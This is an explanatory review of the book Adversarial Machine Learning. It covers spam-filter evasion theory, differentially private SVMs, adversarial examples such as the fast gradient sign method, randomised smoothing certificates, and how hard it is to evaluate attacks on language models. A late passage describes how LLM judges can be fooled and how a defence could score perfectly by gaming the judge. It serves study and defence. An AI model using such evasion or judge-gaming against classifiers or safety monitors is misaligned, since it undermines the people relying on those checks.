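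The search is also easy to notice, since all its queries are variations on the message the attacker wants to send. Nelson and colleagues deliberately ignored secrecy to measure how vulnerable a classifier is to the best possible attack. They left open whether similar searches work against a classifier that retrains while the attacker queries it, or against support vector machines that use very many features.

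The book's introduction concludes that learning systems must use classifiers of a certain complexity or risk evasion. The theorems support the warning about simple classifiers, at least for $\ell_1$ costs, but they don't show that a more complex classifier is safe.

### What counts as private

The evasion attacker sees only the classifier's labels, but in the privacy chapter the defender publishes the whole classifier, and the attacker tries to work out what was in the training data. The book's example is a hospital that wants to offer the public a self-assessment tool for swine flu, built from patients' records.

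Removing names from records is not enough to protect privacy. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009) cites the Netflix case, where someone who knows a few of a subscriber's film ratings and their approximate dates can identify that subscriber in the anonymised data. Other researchers had shown with genetic data that published statistics can also identify people.

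Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a property of the procedure that produces the output. Let $M$ be a randomised training procedure, and let $S$ and $S'$ be any two training sets that differ in one record. Then $M$ is $\beta$-differentially private if, for every possible output $t$,

$$\Pr(M(S) = t) \le e^{\beta}\,\Pr(M(S') = t).$$

For continuous outputs, the formula compares probability densities. A smaller $\beta$ means stronger privacy. At $\beta = 0.1$, changing one person's record can make any output at most about 11% more likely, while at $\beta = 3$ it can make an output 20 times as likely. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows every record except one. If the attacker ran the procedure with different guesses for the missing record, the distribution of outputs would be nearly the same each time.

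An ordinary learner fails this test at any $\beta$ because it is deterministic. If changing one record changes the classifier even slightly, the probability of the original output drops from 1 to 0.

### Adding noise to a support vector machine

Rubinstein, Bartlett and colleagues (2009), in *Learning in a Large Function Space*, worked out how to make a support vector machine (SVM) private. An SVM gives each input a score, $w \cdot \phi(x)$, and uses the sign of the score as the label. Here $\phi(x)$ is a list of $F$ features and $w$ is a list of weights. Training on $n$ records chooses the weights that minimise

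$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 + \frac{C}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(y_i, w \cdot \phi(x_i)).$$

The first term keeps the weights small, the second penalises errors, and $C$ sets the balance between them.

The privacy proof depends on stability, which means that changing one record can't change the result much. Each record contributes only a fraction $1/n$ of the error term, and the first term holds the weights in place. If the loss $\ell$ has slope at most $K$ and the feature lists have length at most $\kappa$, then replacing one record changes the weights by at most

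$$\frac{4KC\kappa\sqrt{F}}{n}$$

when the changes to all the weights are added together. The procedure hides this change by adding random noise to each weight. It draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off as $e^{-|z|/\lambda}$. Shifting the weights by a total of $s$ changes the density of any output by a factor of at most $e^{s/\lambda}$. Setting $\lambda$ to the maximum change divided by $\beta$ therefore gives $\beta$-differential privacy.

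With 100 features, 10,000 records, $\beta = 0.1$, and $K$, $C$ and $\kappa$ all equal to 1, $\lambda$ is 0.04 and the noise in any one score has a standard deviation of at most 0.06. The scores lie between −1 and 1, so most labels would stay the same. With 1,000 records, the noise is ten times as large and would be larger than many of the scores. In practice the noise shrinks more slowly as data accumulate, as $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, because $C$ should grow roughly as $\sqrt{n}$ if the SVM is to keep improving.

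Rubinstein and colleagues also proved a guarantee of accuracy. They call a private procedure useful if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its scores are within some tolerance $\tau$ of the ordinary SVM's scores for all relevant inputs at once. This requires $\lambda$ to be small, while privacy requires it to be large. If no feature value exceeds 1, the two conditions are compatible when

$$n \ge \frac{8KC\kappa\sqrt{F}\,(F\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta))}{\beta\tau}.$$

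In the example, with $\tau = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, that takes about 580,000 records. This is far more than the 10,000 above because the guarantee covers the worst possible input, while a typical score has much less noise.

Many SVMs use a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs and can implicitly represent infinitely many features. Publishing such a classifier usually means listing the training points that define it, which reveals the data the defender wants to protect. Rubinstein and colleagues solved this with a technique that Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht had developed to speed up training. The technique draws random vectors $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_m$ from a distribution that depends only on the kernel, and uses $\cos(\rho_j \cdot x)$ and $\sin(\rho_j \cdot x)$, suitably scaled, as features. With enough random vectors, the similarities computed from these features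 come close to the kernel's. The vectors contain no information about the data, so the defender can publish them and add noise only to the $2m$ weights.

More random features give a better approximation but also require more noise. Rubinstein and colleagues balanced the two and showed that the achievable $\beta$ is roughly proportional to $1/(\tau^3 n)$. At the same level of privacy, halving the tolerance $\tau$ therefore takes about eight times as many records.

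### Adding noise before training

Noise added to the finished weights has to be large if a single record could move them far. Chaudhuri and colleagues proposed objective perturbation, which instead adds a random linear term to the training objective, the formula that the learner minimises. The learner then finds the exact minimum of the altered formula. The size of this noise doesn't depend on how far one record can move the weights. In both their theory and their experiments, objective perturbation was generally more accurate than adding noise to the finished weights.

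However, Chaudhuri and colleagues' method needs a smoother loss, because its proof requires a second derivative and the standard SVM loss has a kink. They therefore round off the kink and train a close variant of the SVM. Rubinstein and colleagues' method works with the standard loss.

The two groups' accuracy guarantees are not directly comparable, because Rubinstein and colleagues compare the private and ordinary classifiers at the same value of $C$, while Chaudhuri and colleagues allow for the possibility that privacy changes the best setting. Designers usually choose settings such as $C$ by testing several values on data, and the choice itself can reveal something about those data. To limit this leak, Chaudhuri and colleagues train classifiers with different settings on separate parts of the data and pick one partly at random, which takes considerably more data.

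### How much accuracy privacy rules out

Rubinstein and colleagues also proved that no procedure can combine very high accuracy with strong privacy. They constructed two training sets that differ in one record but produce SVMs whose scores differ by $2\tau$. An accurate procedure must usually produce something within $\tau$ of the correct SVM in each case, so it must usually give different outputs for the two sets. If it succeeds with probability $1-\delta$, some output is at least $(1-\delta)/\delta$ times as likely with one set as with the other, and therefore

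$$\beta \ge \ln\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}.$$

For $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta$ must be at least 2.9. With a Gaussian kernel, the minimum rises as the kernel narrows, because more training sets can then differ from each other in one record and still produce clearly different classifiers.

These results apply only to extreme accuracy, though the book's introduction describes them as fundamental limits on combining strong privacy with accuracy. The first bound holds when $\tau$ is below $\sqrt{C}/(2n)$, which is 0.00005 for $C = 1$ and 10,000 records. Few applications need scores that precise. The bounds also limit how closely a private classifier can match the SVM's scores, but a classifier could label new inputs just as well without matching them. Rubinstein and colleagues left open what limits apply at ordinary tolerances.

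## How does the book relate to research on deep learning, and how has it been received?

The query counts in Part III matter to an attacker who sees only a classifier's labels. Around 2012, researchers in deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, came to evasion while trying to understand their own networks rather than defend them. They had full access to those networks.

### Images that fool neural networks

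Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\min_r \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

The second condition keeps all $m$ pixel values in the valid range. The researchers could solve the problem only approximately, but for every image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled every altered photograph in one set as an ostrich.

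Random noise does far less damage than calculated changes. On handwritten digits, noise that made the images hardly readable still left 51% correctly classified, while calculated changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Many adversarial examples also transferred to other models. Those made for one linear classifier fooled a network with two hidden layers 48% of the time, while random noise of twice the strength fooled it only 5%.

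In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, whereas early explanations had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. If an attacker may change each input value by at most $\varepsilon$, the way to raise a linear classifier's score the most is to increase every value with a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and decrease every value with a negative weight by $\varepsilon$. With $n$ values and weights of average magnitude $m$, the score rises by $\varepsilon m n$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.007 and $m$ is 0.01, the score rises by 0.007 for 100 values, but by 10.5 for the 150,000 values of a small colour photograph.

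Lowd and Meek's attacker faces the same kind of classifier but does best by changing a single feature, because an $\ell_1$ cost measures the total change. When the limit applies to each value separately, the attacker can change all of them without penalty. An $\ell_1$ cost suits spam, since a spammer loses something with every altered word. For images, a limit on each value is more suitable because people overlook a faint change spread over every pixel.

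The linear argument led to a fast attack on neural networks, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $J$ is the penalty that training minimises, $\theta$ is the set of network parameters, and the gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows how each input value affects the penalty. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, people can still easily read the altered images of handwritten digits, but one network misclassified 89.4% of them. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained a network of the same kind on both altered and clean images, and the error rate on altered images fell to 17.9%. When this network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

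### Two ways to measure an attack

Much of the research that followed kept this set-up, in which the attacker makes a small change to an image, usually using the network's gradients, and the researcher reports how accurate the network remains. The book's attackers, by contrast, have motives, costs and limited knowledge, and may tamper with the training data long before they need to get a particular input past the classifier.

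The book's theory of evasion offers little assurance against gradient attacks. An attacker who has the model doesn't need to query it, so the exponential lower bound on queries for $\ell_2$ costs doesn't apply. Without the model, an attacker can often train a substitute on similar data and rely on attacks against it transferring to the original.

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, object to the idea that an adversarial example should change the input as little as possible. The smallest change that fools a classifier only just crosses its decision boundary. Such changes are useful for studying a model's sensitivity, but a real attacker who can get away with a larger change would use it to make the model as confident as possible in the wrong answer. They recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength, since the classifier that does best on clean data may do worse than others under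 a stronger attack. They cite Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who used high-confidence attacks to break several defences that had seemed to work against minimal ones.

The narrower set-up did make results easy to compare, because a limit on pixel changes is precise and anyone can test a new defence against it. The book's threat models are more realistic, but a result about the effect of 101 poisoned emails on SpamBayes is harder to compare with a result about another system.

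### Who discovered what

Biggio and Roli date the first work on adversarial machine learning to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied evasion of spam filters. Lowd and Meek followed soon after. Biggio and Roli say deep-learning researchers later rediscovered much of what was already known in the older field, including attacks through substitute models. The 2020 survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* makes the same complaint about recent papers on deep networks.

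The two lines of research met in 2013. That year Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files succeeded for only 0.025% of the files, and suggested that the nonlinearity made the detector robust. Biggio and his co-authors suspected that the attack was unsuited to a nonlinear classifier. They followed the gradient of the classifier's score and evaded both nonlinear support vector machines and neural networks. Šrndić and Laskov were among the co-authors, and in 2014 they used the method to show that PDF detectors of this type were vulnerable.

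Blaine Nelson, one of the book's authors, also co-wrote the 2013 paper and so helped to develop gradient attacks on neural networks. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) describes the discoveries by Biggio's and Szegedy's teams as concurrent. Biggio's team published first, but Goodfellow's earliest written record of Szegedy's work is an email from 2012.

Deep networks arguably still raised a new question: why would a network that recognises objects well fail on an altered image that looks unchanged? A spam filter's failure is much easier to explain, because the spammer visibly adds innocent words to a message and the filter counts words. Biggio and Roli themselves report that Szegedy's team expected obvious changes to the objects or the background and was surprised to find almost none. The finding cast doubt on what the networks had learned, even where nobody had a reason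 to attack them.

The linear explanation weakens the contrast, because it implies that simple classifiers have the same flaw when they have enough inputs. The older field can therefore reasonably be credited with treating evasion as a security problem and with several of the methods. The deep-learning work showed that imperceptible changes are enough to cause errors, and led people to ask why.

### Deep learning in the book

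The book says very little about deep learning. Its index lists deep neural networks only on pages 44 and 48, both in the chapter that classifies attacks, and in the glossary. It lists no pages for them in the introduction, which includes the history of the field, or in the final chapter, which covers future research. By comparison, it lists nearly 40 pages for principal component analysis.

The reference list is a little more up to date than the text. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) cite the paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, though they misprint its title as "Explaining and harnessing adversarial challenges". They also cite the 2013 paper Nelson wrote with Biggio, work by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues on attacking deep networks through substitute models, and a 2017 paper on transferable adversarial examples. They do not cite the paper by Szegedy and colleagues that introduced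 the term "adversarial examples".

In an endorsement at the front of the book, Richard Lippmann of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory credits it with analysing "recently discovered surprising weaknesses in deep learning systems". This is misleading, because the book mentions such weaknesses only in a few passages and some references.

### What later classifications kept

The book's classification of attacks has lasted better than its choice of systems. Biggio and Roli keep all three axes of the classification in their own threat model and cite the group's 2006, 2010 and 2011 papers as the source.

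They also add distinctions that the original axes left out, such as error specificity, which is whether the attacker wants a particular wrong label or any wrong label. The Berkeley group didn't need this distinction because with two classes there is only one wrong label. Some deep-learning papers call an attack "targeted" when it aims at a particular wrong label, while in the book the word means that the attacker cares about particular inputs. An attempt to get one specific photograph misread as anything else is targeted only in the book's sense.

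The other main addition describes how much the attacker knows about the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. A "white-box" attacker knows all four. A "gray-box" attacker typically knows the features and the algorithm, and a "black-box" attacker has only a rough idea of each of the four. The Berkeley group discussed the attacker's knowledge under threat modelling but didn't make it part of the classification.

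In slides from 2022, Biggio arranges the main attacks by two of the original axes:

| | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test data | Evasion | Sponge attacks | Model stealing, model inversion, membership inference |
| Training data | Backdoors, targeted poisoning | Indiscriminate poisoning, sponge poisoning | None listed |

Sponge attacks use inputs that make a model consume as much time or energy as possible. Their cell was empty in Biggio and Roli's earlier version of the table, although Barreno and colleagues had mentioned a similar attack on a slow image filter in 2010. The last cell is still empty, even though the Berkeley group described a privacy attack that uses planted training messages.

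### Open problems and what became of them

The book's last chapter, *Adversarial Machine Learning Challenges* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), reviews the group's contributions and lists open problems. It closely resembles the end of Nelson's thesis, with private learning added to the contributions. Nelson posed 19 open questions in the thesis, 12 of them about evasion.

Several of those 12 describe research that soon followed. Nelson asked what an attacker could learn from a substitute classifier trained on similar data, and using such a substitute became a standard method. He also asked how much seeing a numerical score instead of a label would help the attacker. If the score is linear in $D$ features, $D+1$ queries are enough to reconstruct the classifier completely. Later attacks on deep networks used such scores.

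Another question was whether a defender could detect an attacker's queries and answer them falsely. Nelson saw a danger in this, since an attacker might trick the defender into giving legitimate users wrong answers. Biggio lists a 2020 paper by S. Chen and colleagues on detecting attacks from a history of queries, so researchers have worked on at least the detection part.

For classifiers that answer partly at random, Nelson proposed a new version of the minimal adversarial cost:

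$$\inf_x \left[ A(x) + \lambda \Pr(f(x) = \text{detected}) \right]$$

The attacker weighs the cost of a disguise against the chance of being caught, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. (The thesis uses the probability of the opposite label, apparently by mistake, because the attacker would then gain by being caught.) The attacker learns less from each query when the answers are random, but Nelson knew of no proof that this makes evasion harder. Seven years later, Biggio and Roli still considered the value of randomisation an open issue.

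The more general problems are about how to build secure learners. One proposal is to design the classifier as a player in a game against a rational attacker. Nelson points out an odd weakness in the first classifier of this type, by Dalvi and colleagues. It is built on the assumption that a rational spammer would disguise a bad message, so it may pass an obviously bad one, and a spammer can evade it by changing nothing. Researchers have since developed more rigorous games, but Biggio and Roli doubt that real attackers have the objectives assumed in these games, and note that the methods may not scale to large data sets.

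Nelson also suggested combining several learners with different weaknesses, so that an attack on one would not defeat the rest. Biggio and Roli later reported that combining classifiers can improve security but can also make it worse if the designer combines them badly.

Nelson knew of no research on insiders, who could mislabel training data, insert examples that no outsider could produce, or bypass a defence such as RONI. Keeping the training data secret may not protect a classifier either, because an attacker can often approximate the classifier without that data. Nelson therefore suggested hiding smaller details or changing the selection of features during an attack, but he gave no evidence that either would work for long.

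### Guarantees and their limits

Rubinstein has continued to work on these questions, including on certified robustness, a direct attempt to end the cycle of new attacks and defences. A certificate is a proof that no change smaller than some radius $r$ can alter a classifier's label for a given input. If a filter correctly detects a malicious message, the certified radius is a lower bound on what the book calls the minimal adversarial cost.

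One popular method, randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes a vote on the label. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the two most common labels have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the radius is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. In practice the method uses cautious estimates of the two probabilities. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_1 = 0.9$ and $p_2 = 0.1$, the radius is 0.64. This gives randomness a provable use, but it doesn't settle Nelson's question about queries.

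Cullen, Montague and two colleagues, including Rubinstein, argue in *Position* (2025) that such certificates do not yet make a model secure. A certificate shows only that the label is stable, so the label may still be wrong. If an attacker has already altered an image enough to change its label, the altered image can be certified with the wrong label. A classifier that gives every input the same label would have a certificate for all of them.

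The choice of distance also matters, because the radius above uses straight-line distance and an attacker may prefer to change every pixel slightly. In a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by one of its 255 possible steps moves the image a distance of about 1.5. That is well outside the radius of 0.64, so the certificate doesn't cover a change that nobody would notice.

Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommend that only trusted users see them. They accept that a partial guarantee is still an improvement, but worry that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other protections. They call the likely result "security theater". The objection is strongest where nobody checks the labels. If a defender knows that an input is genuine and correctly classified, the certificate guarantees that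 the classification will stay correct for any change within the distance it covers.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) are pessimistic about the field as a whole in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*. They write that after a decade of work, researchers had still not solved the "toy" problem of small changes to images, and many had tested their defences poorly. Large language models make progress harder, because they have no single task and an attacker can type anything. The book's game adds up costs that depend on each input's true label, but an open question put to a chatbot has no single correct answer to use as a label.

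Researchers therefore often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. The judge can make mistakes, and an attack may fool it too. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence could run the same judge internally and block whatever it flags, which would earn a perfect score without making the system safe. For scientific progress, they recommend studying small problems with exact definitions. Others reply that the problems have become harder because the field has moved from toy examples to real systems. The book supports both views to some extent, since its theorems depend on exact definitions and its case studies use software that people relied on.

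### Endorsements, citations and teaching

Independent reviews of the book are hard to find, and the published praise comes from experts close to the work. The publisher prints endorsements by Lippmann and by Fabio Roli of the University of Cagliari, who calls the book timely and its style authoritative but inclusive. Lippmann co-edited the 2010 journal issue that contained *The security of machine learning*. Roli co-wrote a workshop report with Joseph, Nelson and Tygar in 2013 and a book chapter with Nelson and Rubinstein in 2014.

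The publisher counts 31 citations of the book, though such counts miss part of the literature. The group's influence is easier to see in citations of its papers. Rando and colleagues cite the 2006 paper, and Cullen and colleagues cite the 2011 paper for the idea of measuring the cost to an attacker. Biggio and Roli mention the book as one sign that the field is established, but take the classification from the papers.

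University syllabuses that assign the book are hard to find, though course sites at Columbia and the University of Texas at Dallas host some of the group's papers. A teacher could use the book for its proofs and its case studies, which follow an attack from the threat model to the defence and its failures. A course on current systems would need other material on deep learning.

Two other textbooks fit such a course more easily. Vorobeychik and Kantarcioglu's 2018 book, also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, follows its chapters on evasion and poisoning with chapters on defences against them, and has a separate chapter on deep learning. *Adversarial Learning and Secure AI* includes student projects, and Mark Coates of McGill University writes in an endorsement that these allow it to serve as the core of a graduate course.
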